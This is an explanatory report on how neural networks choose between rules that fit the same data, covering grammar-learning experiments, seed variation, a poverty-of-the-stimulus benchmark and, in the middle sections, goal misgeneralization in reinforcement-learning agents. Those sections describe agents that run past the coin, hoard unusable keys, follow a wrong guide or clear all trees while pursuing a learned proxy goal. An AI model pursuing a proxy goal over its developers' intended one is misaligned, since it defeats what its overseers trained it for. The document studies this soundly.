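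Only one architecture learned the hierarchical rule on both tasks, with median scores of 99% and 94%. The researchers gave it the correct phrase structure of each sentence, and it combined words in an order that followed that structure. Its scores fell to 5% and 7% when the structures were incorrect. Adding brackets that marked the correct structure to an ordinary GRU's input didn't produce a hierarchical preference. Both this network and the ordinary GRU could learn either rule when the training data included inputs that distinguished the two rules, so the architecture didn't force the hierarchical result.

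### Transformers and longer training

The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, uses attention instead of a running summary of the input. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers had a strong bias toward the linear rule, and concluded that their success with real language came mainly from large training sets.

Longer training changed the result. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained transformers with two to ten layers for 300,000 steps, using ten random seeds for each depth. Early in training, when earlier researchers had stopped, the networks did almost perfectly on in-distribution questions, but networks of the best depth averaged less than 40% on distinguishing questions and less than 50% on distinguishing tense sentences. Both averages eventually rose to around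 80%.

The rule a network learned also depended on its depth. Most networks of intermediate depth learned the hierarchical rule, but very shallow and very deep ones rarely did. The earlier studies had used networks with one to three layers, or with twelve. Murty and colleagues also measured how closely each network's internal computations resembled a tree of phrases. The networks with the most tree-like computations generalized best. But the trees became more like the correct ones during training even in networks that failed on inputs that distinguish the two rules, so a network can represent phrase structure without using it to form questions.

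In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found another reason for the conflicting results. Earlier studies had trained networks to produce a question from a statement and calculated the loss only on the question. Murty's team had trained theirs as language models, which also have to predict each word of the statement from the words before it.

Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on up to five grammar tasks, with five seeds each. Only language modelling led to consistently high scores on inputs where the two rules give different answers. On English questions it averaged about 75%, with some seeds reaching 100% and others doing much worse. The other objectives did poorly on most tasks despite equally long training, so stopping too early can't fully explain their low scores. Recurrent networks also learned the hierarchical rule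 for questions when trained as language models.

A language model has to learn the patterns of the whole sentence, including which verbs agree with which nouns. A hierarchical grammar may describe all of these patterns more simply than separate rules about word order, even though the linear rule looks simpler on its own. To test this, the researchers compared hierarchical and linear grammars using a measure that balances simplicity against fit to the data. Networks tended to generalize hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar scored better, and did not in a case where the linear grammar scored better.

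### Two rules in one network

In the same study, the researchers looked for both rules inside a single network. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, components that each separately determine which earlier words to use. The researchers switched off some of the heads without changing any weights.

After 15,000 training steps, one network gave the hierarchical answer to 30% of distinguishing questions. The researchers used 100 such questions to choose which heads to keep, and found a smaller network within it that gave the hierarchical answer 100% of the time. They also searched for heads that did well on the training data but badly on the distinguishing questions, and found a network that scored 0% on distinguishing questions and still got every in-distribution question right.

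The researchers could find the linear subnetwork from about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one from about step 9,000, when the full network was still at 5%. They could usually still find both at the end of training. When they added 10,000 examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule to the 100,000 training examples, they could no longer find a linear subnetwork, even after trying 128 settings of the search. When they instead added examples that fitted only the linear rule, they could not find a hierarchical subnetwork.

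The same search failed on untrained networks, so it wasn't creating the rules from nothing. But it used distinguishing questions to select the heads, so it shows only that some of the network's components could carry out each rule by themselves, not that the full network runs both rules side by side. In networks with only one head per layer, the search found neither rule, although the full networks averaged about 70% on distinguishing questions. The search may have failed partly because these networks' six heads allow only 2⁶ = 64 combinations, compared with about 280 trillion for the usual 48.

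### Data complexity and the choice of rule

Qin and colleagues kept the architecture and objective fixed and changed the data. They trained six-layer transformers as language models on question formation, using the same 50 random seeds in each condition. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on in-distribution questions, regardless of how they performed on questions that distinguish the two rules.

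The important difference was in the statements that the networks only had to copy. In a centre-embedded sentence, a clause interrupts the main clause, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". In a right-branching sentence, the extra clause comes at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". A network can usually predict the verb in a right-branching sentence from the noun just before it. In a centre-embedded sentence, the network has to track a subject from further back, and phrase structure becomes a more efficient guide than word order.

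None of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule when training included no centre-embedded statements, but most did when all the copied statements were centre-embedded. The training questions were the same in both cases and fitted both rules, so the networks had used the statements to choose a rule for questions, as some linguists think children do.

The training objective may explain why McCoy's recurrent networks gained less from similar statements. A network whose loss covers only its output can copy a sentence word by word without working out its structure. A language model, by contrast, has to predict each word before seeing it.

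Small changes to the mixture had large effects:

| Copied statements | Typical result on distinguishing questions |
|---|---|
| All centre-embedded | Hierarchical rule |
| 1% right-branching | Hierarchical rule much less likely |
| 99% right-branching | Linear rule |
| All right-branching | Neither rule, about 25% correct |

The sentences contained four auxiliaries ("do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't"), so a network that guessed would score 25%. Overall, the study concludes that simple data lead networks to learn the linear rule, but in question formation networks learned it only if the data included a few complex sentences. Networks that had never seen a centre-embedded sentence apparently had no consistent way to handle one.

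The tense task gave similar results. When only 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most networks scored below chance on right-branching sentences for which the two rules give different answers. When the share was 50%, most learned the hierarchical rule for both kinds of sentence.

### Stable and unstable runs

Many networks didn't settle on either rule. Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and measured how much its accuracy on distinguishing questions changed between tests. They averaged these changes over the T tests:

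TV = (1/T) × the sum of |Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁|,

where Aₜ is the accuracy at test t and TV stands for total variation. With 150 tests, a network that climbs once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of 1/150, or about 0.007. One whose accuracy moves by 30 percentage points between each pair of tests has a total variation of 0.3.

The researchers trained networks on five mixtures of centre-embedded and right-branching statements. The stable runs all ended at 100% or 0% accuracy, so each had settled on one of the two rules. Other runs swung between high and low accuracy, in some cases until the end of training. The rule such a network appears to follow can depend on when training stops. These runs had loss and in-distribution accuracy as steady as those of the stable runs, so neither measure would have revealed the instability.

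Runs were most often unstable when the mixture contained substantial amounts of both kinds of statement. With 10% right-branching statements, some stable runs settled on the hierarchical rule and others on the linear one. On the original question dataset, all the networks first followed the linear rule. Some then moved towards the hierarchical rule at different times, and many went back and forth. Earlier studies had reported averages, which hid these reversals.

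### Data diversity and commitment

A network can also be stable without having learned a general rule. Qin and colleagues showed this by varying the diversity of the copied statements, which they defined as the number of different sentence structures. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" count as one structure because only the words differ. Every training set had 50,000 questions and 50,000 centre-embedded statements, and only the diversity of the statements changed.

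When the training data had fewer than five sentence structures, training was stable, but the networks settled on neither rule. Those trained on a single structure applied the hierarchical rule to sentences with that structure or a similar one, and guessed on the rest. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable. With at least 50, the networks reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

The same sequence occurred with data that favoured the linear rule. Right-branching statements allow little variety, so the researchers made 99% of the statements right-branching and varied the structures of the remaining 1%. The diversity of these 500 sentences, in a training set of 100,000 examples, determined whether the networks memorized, became unstable or committed to the linear rule.

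Complexity therefore affected which rule the networks learned, and diversity affected whether they learned a general rule. When the rest of the data favoured the wrong rule, more diverse data made the networks more likely to commit to it. The low-diversity result also qualifies the claim that stable runs always commit to a rule, because a network can answer consistently by learning a patchwork that covers the structures it has seen.

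### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on the coin-collecting game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way.

This is goal misgeneralization. If the agent had run into walls instead, its abilities would have failed to generalize, and nobody could have inferred much about its goal. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test of whether a goal explains the agent's movements better than an arbitrary set of habits would. The test worked in a very small maze, but they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

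Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. Agents trained without such levels still collected the coin slightly more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin had some influence on their behaviour, but less than their tendency to move right.

In another experiment, an agent earned rewards for reaching a yellow line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. As with the "blick", either choice was consistent with its training. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalized by colour rather than shape.

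A network can also learn to pursue something that was a useful step towards the intended goal. In a game called Keys and Chests, each chest needed a key, and only opening chests gave a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting all of them was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

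The CoinRun agent had two parts that learned different goals, and neither goal was to reach the coin. The "actor", which chose the agent's moves, learned to move right. The "critic", which estimated how much reward would follow from each situation, learned to favor reaching the wall at the end of the level, and gave it high values whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made this wall passable, the actor walked through it in all 114 trials, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

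### Misleading guides and disappearing trees

Shah and colleagues added a condition to the definition of goal misgeneralization: the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They also found a case in an agent that other researchers had built. The agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a guide that used a wrong order, the agent kept following and lost more and more reward, although standing still would usually have given a better score. The agent could observe these losses, so it had the information it needed to abandon the guide.

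When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. In this environment, that failure of capability did less damage than competently following the wrong guide.

In another of their examples, the agent's own progress created the situation in which the two rules differed. The agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While it was still clumsy, it always gained by chopping faster, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" required the same improvements. Once it became skilled, it cut down all the trees in most of its environments and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

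### Training on rare distinguishing levels

The success of a few random coins suggests adding some levels that distinguish between the two rules, but the training process has to give those levels enough weight. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how rare distinguishing levels can be before standard training fails. They used the mazes with cheese in the corner, mazes where the cheese was usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with further tests at zero and 100%.

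Standard training draws levels at random and maximizes the average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of the mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If α is 1%, training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can produce this mouse. In a new set of mazes where the cheese is never in the corner, it could fail nearly every time.

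The researchers compared this with training that minimizes the largest expected regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. A second process, called the adversary, tries to select training levels where the agent's regret is high. If a mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep selecting mazes where the mouse misses a reward by doing so, even if such mazes were rare at first. A perfect agent that can see the whole level has no regret in any level, so an agent within 0.01 of the optimum for this objective falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible return, on average, in any mixture of the available levels.

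This guarantee assumes that the adversary finds the highest-regret level and that the reward is correct there. Real methods only approximate such an adversary. One keeps a collection of high-regret levels and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also creates new levels by making small random changes to these.

In the corner mazes and in Keys and Chests, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished the two goals. In the dish mazes, 1% was enough to prevent this. All the regret-based methods worked in the corner mazes at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. Some mice with results between complete failure and success could find the cheese only in part of the maze, so they weren't committed to either goal.

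The regret-based methods failed when distinguishing levels were so rare that the adversary had few or none to work with. In the main experiments, ACCEL couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed changes that could do this, ACCEL prevented the wrong goal even if the original training levels included no distinguishing ones, but it still depended on someone to include the relevant kind of change.

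The methods also had to estimate regret, because the best possible return in a level is usually unknown. They used the best return the agent had ever achieved in that level instead. In Keys and Chests, the distinguishing levels had few chests, and an agent was unlikely to achieve a high return there by chance, so the estimates made these levels look less useful than they were. ACCEL did worse than standard training as a result. The researchers could calculate the best return exactly only because the games were simple. When they did, ACCEL avoided the wrong goal in all three environments, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000.

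### Variation between random seeds

Networks trained on the same data can still learn different rules. McCoy's simple recurrent networks with content-based attention differed only in their random seed, yet the share of hierarchical answers ranged from 17% to 90%. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues reported this effect, called underspecification, in practical systems in 2020.

The same average score can result from very different outcomes. If the mean is 75%, every network might apply the hierarchical rule three quarters of the time, or three quarters of the networks might always apply it and the rest never. Researchers therefore need to examine individual runs over time. Qin and colleagues could see the clusters at 0% and 100% clearly only after they separated stable runs from unstable ones.

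Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed these differences in language models trained on ordinary text. They compared five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. If two models give the next word w probabilities p(w) and q(w), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

the sum over all words of p(w) × log(p(w)/q(w)).

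The divergence is zero when the models make identical predictions. If one model gives two possible words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4 ≈ 0.19, using natural logarithms.

The differences between the models changed in four phases. Until about step 16, all the models gave nearly equal probability to every word. Between steps 16 and 256, they became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then became less alike until about step 2,000, as they began to use the surrounding words in different ways. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ones ended training about as different from one another as they had started. The models' predictions of the text improved almost throughout training, even while the models were becoming less alike.

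By the end of training, models from different seeds made similar predictions for common words and for function words such as "the" and "of", but their predictions for rare words were further apart than at the start. Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases when models had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

The study measured models' predictions, not the rules they follow. Two models can make the same predictions on almost all ordinary text but form questions differently when a relative clause comes before the main auxiliary. They can also follow the same grammatical rule but disagree about which noun is likely to come next.

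### From small networks to large ones

Small experiments are better evidence of what can happen in large models than of how often it will happen. Several kinds of networks learned an unintended rule from correct feedback and still performed perfectly on data from the training distribution. They learned it because the feedback didn't distinguish the two rules, or did so too rarely. Feedback can have this problem whatever the size of the model.

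Predictions about which rule a larger network will learn are much less certain. Researchers had concluded that transformers tend to learn the linear rule, but two years later, longer training on the same tasks reversed that conclusion. The effect of size isn't consistent either. Murty and colleagues found that adding layers helped only up to a point, whereas in the seed comparison the larger language models agreed with one another more. The share of distinguishing levels needed to prevent a network from learning the wrong goal differed tenfold between two similar maze games, so a threshold from one is a poor guide to other systems.

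Large language models also train on far more varied text, which, judging by the grammar experiments, should make stable rules for English questions more likely. The outcome is less clear when a developer teaches a new behaviour with a narrow set of similar examples, which may be closer to the low-diversity condition. Qin and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold at larger scales or when a network learns many tasks.

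Large models are also harder to study this way. Researchers can train a small network 50 times to see how often each rule emerges, but repeating the full training of a large model is usually too expensive. In the small experiments, researchers also knew both rules from the start and had inputs on which the two rules gave different answers. Someone testing a large model may not know which other rules fit its training data, or therefore which inputs would distinguish them.

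## How do parameter setting and gradient descent compare on the same evidence?

Suppose a learner has to choose between two grammars, A and B, and hears statements paired with their matching questions. In 90% of the pairs, the question fits both grammars. In 8% it fits only A, and in 2% it fits only B. The pairs arrive in random order. A child might get input like this in a town where most people speak one dialect and a few speak another.

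A triggering learner, a variational learner and a neural network can all end up with 0.8 on this input, but the number measures something different in each.

### Three meanings of 0.8

The triggering learner holds one grammar at a time. With only two grammars to choose from, it switches whenever it hears a pair that fits only the other one. While it holds A, the chance that the next pair makes it switch is 2%. While it holds B, the chance is 8%. Let π be the share of the time that it holds A. Over a long period it has to leave A as often as it returns, so

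0.02π = 0.08(1 − π), which gives π = 0.8.

On average, the learner keeps A for 50 pairs and then B for 12.5. At any moment it uses a single grammar for everything.

The variational learner keeps both grammars and picks one for each sentence. Grammar A fails on 2% of the pairs and grammar B on 8%, so the probability of picking A levels off at 0.08 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 0.8.

Language models usually train on cross-entropy, a loss equal to −log of the probability that the model gave to the correct output. Suppose nothing in a statement indicates which dialect the speaker uses. If the network gives A's question a probability of q and B's question the rest, its average loss on the pairs where the grammars differ is

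−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q).

The loss is lowest when 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), so q = 0.8. It is then 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a network that gives each question a probability of 0.5, and 0.93 for one that gives A a probability of 0.99. Cross-entropy therefore penalizes a network for putting nearly all its probability on the more common grammar when the evidence is mixed.

The network can do better if the context separates the dialects. If speakers of B talk only about unicorns and everyone else only about newts, as in the example of the two annotators, the network can learn which grammar goes with which animal, and its loss falls towards zero. A less reliable cue reduces the loss by less. If everyone uses A in half of the distinguishing pairs, and only 60% of speakers use it in the other half, a network that can tell the halves apart will give A probabilities of 1 and 0.6, which still average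 0.8.

To see how the learners differ, suppose each stops learning and then answers ten questions on which the grammars disagree. The network in this table can't distinguish the dialects.

| Learner | Chance that all ten answers follow A |
|---|---|
| Triggering learner | 80% |
| Variational learner | 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% |
| Network that picks answers at random according to its probabilities | 11% |
| Network that always gives its most probable answer | 100% |

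The variational learner and the network that picks at random look the same here, but sentences that depend on the grammar in two places could tell them apart. The variational learner uses one grammar for the whole sentence, so its choices in the two places always match. A network predicts one word at a time, so its choices match only if it has learned that the two features go together.

### Updates, ambiguity and order

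The learners also differ in how much a single pair changes them. One pair can make the triggering learner switch grammars, which changes every distinguishing question it forms later. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a probability of 0.8 for A, the variational learner raises that probability to 0.802 after a pair that fits only A and lowers it to 0.792 after a pair that fits only B. Pairs that fit only A are four times as common, so the changes balance over ten such pairs (8 × 0.002 = 2 × 0.008).

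A network reaches the same balance. Suppose a single trained number z determines the probability of A, q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Gradient descent on cross-entropy raises z in proportion to 1 − q after a pair that follows A, and lowers it in proportion to q after a pair that follows B. Both learners' updates are proportional to their error, so they level off at the same value. But the variational learner adjusts the probability of a whole grammar, while a real network adjusts weights that also affect many other outputs.

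Ambiguous pairs have no effect on the triggering learner. They don't change the variational learner's probability on average, but they make it fluctuate more. With a learning rate of 0.01, the probability varies around 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, compared with about 0.03 if the learner ignored the ambiguous pairs. These pairs make up most of a network's training data, and the network learns from them how to form questions at all. The weights that produce the right answers on them may already favour one rule on the unambiguous pairs.

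Order affects the triggering learner most, because it always holds the grammar that fits the latest distinguishing pair. The table shows the results when 1,000 pairs include the same 80 that fit only A and 20 that fit only B, but all of one kind come before any of the other. The variational learner starts at 0.5, and the figures are averages.

| Learner | Pairs that fit only B come last | Pairs that fit only B come first |
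|---|---|---|
| Triggering learner | Holds B | Holds A |
| Variational learner, learning rate 0.01 | Probability of A is 0.63 | Probability of A is 0.74 |
| Variational learner, learning rate 0.1 | Probability of A is 0.12 | Probability of A is almost 1 |

Network training usually shuffles the data and goes through it several times, which prevents extreme orders like these. But if a developer trains a network on A and then fine-tunes it on B, the later data can have a disproportionate effect, as it does for a variational learner with a high learning rate.

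The symbolic learners can represent only the grammars that a linguist has listed, and mixtures of them. They can't learn to use B for unicorns unless that rule is on the list. A network can learn such a rule even if no one has thought of it, but it can also learn a patchwork that fits no grammar.

This restriction lets a symbolic learner generalize from one observation to many kinds of sentence. For example, a single head-direction setting covers both verbs and prepositions. One training example can also affect many of a network's outputs, because they share weights, but an example that changes how the network orders verbs may not change how it orders prepositions. That depends on how the network computes each of them, which depends on its earlier training.

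### Giving a network linguistic biases

McCoy, Grant and colleagues (2020), in *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning*, used this dependence on earlier training to give a network the kind of connections that grammatical parameters provide. In the theory of syllables they used, every language has the same four constraints: syllables should begin with a consonant, syllables should not end with one, speakers should not add sounds, and speakers should not drop them. Languages differ in which constraints take priority. One language leaves the input "kep" unchanged, another drops the last consonant to give "ke", and another adds a vowel to give "ke.pa". The possible rankings produce only eight different patterns, so choosing a ranking is much like setting a few grammatical parameters.

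The researchers used meta-learning, which trains a network to learn new tasks quickly. In each round, the training program picks a language and trains a copy of the network on 100 words from that language. It measures the copy's errors on 100 other words, then adjusts the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would make fewer errors. It discards the copy and repeats with another language.

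After training the network on up to 20,000 languages, the researchers tested it on 1,000 new ones. It got 98.8% of new words exactly right after 100 examples, while the same network with random starting weights got 6.5%.

The network with meta-learned weights had also learned that some patterns imply others. For example, a language that adds a consonant to the start of a vowel–consonant word must also add one to a word that is just a vowel. The researchers trained the network only on vowel–consonant words and tested it on single-vowel words. Across 24 dependencies like this one, the network with meta-learned weights did well and the one with random weights did poorly. One kind of observation therefore changed the network's behaviour on another kind, although it had no explicit list of rankings.

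Unlike a fixed list of grammars, these biases were preferences that data could override. The network could still learn languages whose ranking changed with the shape of the word, but it needed about 97 times as many examples as it did for languages with a consistent ranking. With random starting weights, it needed 3.6 times as many. The biases also depended on the languages used in meta-learning, which included no words longer than five sounds. The network could generalize from words of up to four sounds to words of five, but its accuracy was only 59% when generalizing from five to six.

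### Distilling a Bayesian prior

McCoy and Griffiths applied this method to sentence patterns in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025). They based their work on a symbolic learner from *One model for the learning of language* (Yang and Piantadosi, 2022). That learner builds possible grammars from simple operations, such as joining and repeating, and gives each grammar a prior, which is its probability before the learner has seen any data. Grammars with shorter definitions have higher priors.

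McCoy and Griffiths sampled 25,000 artificial languages from a similar prior and meta-trained an LSTM on them. They tested the network on 56 other artificial languages, training it on between one and 10,000 strings from each. The meta-trained network needed about as much data as the symbolic learner, while an LSTM with random starting weights needed about ten times as much to reach the same score. The symbolic learner took between a minute and seven days to learn a language, and the meta-trained network took at most five minutes.

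The network was also fast enough to train on English. McCoy and Griffiths trained it on 8.6 million words of speech to children and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that come next. The meta-learned weights reduced perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.66. The difference might have been small because the test sentences resembled the training data, which leaves little room for an inductive bias to help.

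McCoy and Griffiths found a clearer benefit for sentences that repeat a structure, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". One of the operations in the prior allows unlimited repetition, and removing it made the network worse at these sentences. The network was also more likely to predict a sentence it had just seen. They had expected this because another operation in the prior copies part of a string, but the effect remained when they removed that operation. They concluded that the method reliably transfers a bias to languages like those in meta-learning, but that its effects on English are less predictable.

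*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that McCoy and Griffiths's network doesn't have a Bayesian prior. A Bayesian learner uses its prior however long it considers the data, whereas meta-learning only gives the network a favourable starting point, after which it trains on ordinary cross-entropy. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on small datasets after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network's training loss kept falling but its loss on new strings rose, especially in languages where few of the test strings had appeared in training.

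They also tested the network on a language in which every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, the longest of which had 16 As, the network got a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths's measure. But it could predict where a string should end only if the string had 38 As or fewer, and training on 100,000 strings raised this limit only to 45. The symbolic learner had found the general rule, which works for any length.

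The perfect score came from a measure that considers only the 25 most common strings, which account for 99.996% of all strings in this language. The measure therefore hardly tests generalization to longer strings. Training also provides little pressure to learn the general rule, because only about one string in five million has more than 38 As.

The criticism is convincing about the word "prior", but a starting point can still be an inductive bias. In the two-feature model, the initial weights determined which of the many perfect fits gradient descent reached. The practical difference is that further training can erase a bias that exists only in the starting weights. Well and colleagues tested one of the 40 networks that McCoy and Griffiths released, though they expect the others to behave similarly.

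Another kind of meta-learning keeps the network's weights fixed on a new task, and the network adapts through its memory of the examples it reads. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes how training on many tasks in this way can produce an approximately Bayesian predictor. Because the weights stay fixed after this training, learning a new task can't erode the bias. Language models learn from examples in their input in a similar way, but *Everything Is Prediction* notes that their predictions can change when someone reorders the examples. A Bayesian learner that treats order as irrelevant should make the same predictions either way.

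### The 2026 benchmark

Children don't start with 25,000 artificial languages, so these experiments don't establish how much a learner needs to know before it hears English. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested networks without such preparation. Their benchmark, released in February 2026 and later revised, covers four parts of English grammar for which children supposedly hear too little evidence:

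- Yes-or-no questions.
- Islands, which are phrases that a question word can't come from. "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" is acceptable, but "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" is not.
- Binding, which determines what words such as "himself" can refer to.
- The contraction "wanna". Speakers say "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The researchers trained transformers, LSTMs and simple models that predict each word from the previous four, using training sets of 10, 30, 50 or 100 million words. About three quarters of the text in the three smaller sets was transcribed speech, including speech to children and film subtitles. To test whether networks could learn from indirect evidence, they removed training sentences that directly supported the right rule for questions or binding. A model got a pair of test sentences right if its perplexity was lower for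 the grammatical one, so guessing would score 50%.

The table gives the transformers' average accuracy over three random seeds. The 100-million-word set includes the direct evidence. The last column shows GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

| Type of sentence | 10 million words | 50 million words | 100 million words | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68% | 72% | 82% | 95% |
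| Questions | 56% | 54% | 52% | 79% |
| Binding | 53% | 65% | 73% | 78% |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 85% | 92% | 44% |

After only 10 million words, the transformers were above chance in all four areas, as Yang and colleagues emphasize, but the margin was small for questions and binding, and the score for questions didn't improve with more data. A network that prefers the hierarchical question 52% of the time has not settled on the hierarchical rule. Averages also hide differences within an area. At 100 million words, the transformers were right 91% of the time on pairs such as "The boy said the girl likes herself" and "The boy said the girl likes himself", but only 55% of the time when the sentence mentioned "the girl's dad" instead of "the girl".

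Direct evidence made little consistent difference. With 50 million words, the transformers scored 54% on questions whether or not the training text included direct evidence. The LSTMs were less consistent across the four areas, and the simple models did badly on binding even with 100 million words. GPT-2 probably scored poorly on "wanna" because of its training data, since the word is rare in written text.

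The researchers also gave small transformers three biases that might resemble those of children, and trained them on 10 million words. One group trained first on an artificial language of matching brackets. In a second group, training encouraged the network's attention to follow the grammatical structure of each sentence. A third group started with a strong bias toward recent words that weakened during training, to imitate a child's growing memory.

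The network with grammatical guidance did best on three broader tests of English grammar, followed by networks with the memory bias. On the new benchmark, the differences were smaller and depended on the type of sentence. Grammatical guidance helped with questions and binding, while brackets and the memory bias together helped with islands. So a bias that improves a network's grammar in general doesn't necessarily help where the evidence is poor. The researchers tried only one version of each bias, so other versions might work better.

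### Do networks show that innate grammar is unnecessary?

The argument for innate grammar is that no general-purpose learner could acquire certain rules from the evidence children get, so children must start with knowledge of grammar. A network that acquired those rules without built-in grammar would be a counterexample to the first claim, even if it learned quite differently from a child. Yang and colleagues think their results challenge the claim that innate syntax is the only way to learn such rules. The results for islands support this view better than the results for questions.

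People can combine familiar ideas in new ways and learn from a few examples, and cognitive scientists have often taken this as evidence that the mind manipulates symbols. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that modern networks can do much of this too. They conclude that symbolic rules may still describe the problems that minds solve, while networks provide a better account of how brains solve them.

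One reply is that networks also have strong biases. The experiments on question formation showed that architecture, depth and training objective can change which rule a network learns. The success of a network without explicit grammar therefore shows at most that the necessary bias doesn't have to be a list of grammatical rules. Some linguists add that networks can approximate almost any pattern, so we can conclude little from their ability to learn human languages. That objection is weaker when the training data are limited, because a network's biases then determine which patterns it learns.

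The amount of data is a more serious problem. According to Griffiths and colleagues, large language models train on trillions of words, while people need roughly 10 million to 100 million, and models trained on that much are far less impressive. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, a much larger model, and it scored above 90% on every type of sentence in their benchmark. This result is a useful check on the test sentences, but it isn't evidence about what a child could learn by age five.

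Networks may also learn differently from children. In studies that the benchmark cites, children's accuracy on questions was 38% between ages three and four and a half, and rose to 80% over roughly the following year. Their accuracy on binding reached about 89% at age six. The transformers never showed a similar rise on questions, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the children had to produce sentences or act them out. Large models also predict words better than people do, which Oh and Linzen (2026) attribute to larger training sets and stronger memory. *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* cautions that even when a network reproduces a human pattern, the cause may be quite different.

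The meta-learning experiments don't favour either side. The networks acquired grammatical biases from languages that researchers had designed to reflect those biases, so their success is compatible with innate grammar. McCoy and Griffiths explicitly avoid claiming that people acquire their biases in this way. The experiments do show that a neural network can have the kind of bias that linguists usually describe with symbols. The dispute about innateness is then about where children's biases come from and whether they are specific to language.

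### How far the analogy with goals extends

Feedback can fit several goals just as it can fit several grammars, so the comparison with grammar is useful for thinking about learned goals. In both cases, it matters whether a learner that follows one rule 80% of the time is switching between rules, choosing at random or following a rule that depends on context.

Linguists can propose a list of possible grammars, but nobody has a comparable list of the goals an agent might learn. Langosco and colleagues could not have discovered that their maze agent followed colour if they hadn't thought to test colour against shape.

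The two also differ in what counts as correct. If everyone around a child forms questions in a certain way, that way is correct in the child's language. But a developer's feedback can consistently reward something the developer doesn't want, as with the engineer who marks flawed code as correct.

The sentences a child overhears also don't depend much on which grammar the child is using, whereas in reinforcement learning an agent's behaviour determines what it experiences. A mouse that always runs to the corner may never reach cheese elsewhere in the maze, and so never get the reward that would favour the intended goal.

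Finally, reward training treats mixed feedback differently from cross-entropy. Suppose an agent has to answer A or B, and gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the preference of a grader who prefers A 80% of the time, with nothing to indicate which preference applies. An agent that answers A 80% of the time gets an average reward of

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

An agent that always answers A gets an average reward of 0.8. Training that fully maximized reward would therefore produce an agent that always answers A, while training with cross-entropy on examples in the same proportions would produce one that assigns A a probability of 0.8.

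## What do language models learn from ambiguous demonstrations and rewards?

Most of the networks described so far started with random weights. A developer who fine-tunes a language model starts with a network that has already learned to predict an enormous amount of text, which requires some knowledge of the people who write it. To predict the next post in a forum argument, for example, the network has to keep track of what each participant wants. When several rules fit the fine-tuning data, some may match a character or a reason that appears often in the pretraining text. A small change to the weights may then be enough to make the network follow such a rule.

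Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea into a theory of AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A persona is a character, with its traits and values, that a language model can enact. According to the theory, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies the user reads. Training on an example input and output should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that output in response to that input.

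Text can also change the Assistant's behaviour by describing it, without demonstrating it. Marks and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When the researchers later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

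### Two explanations for the same preferences

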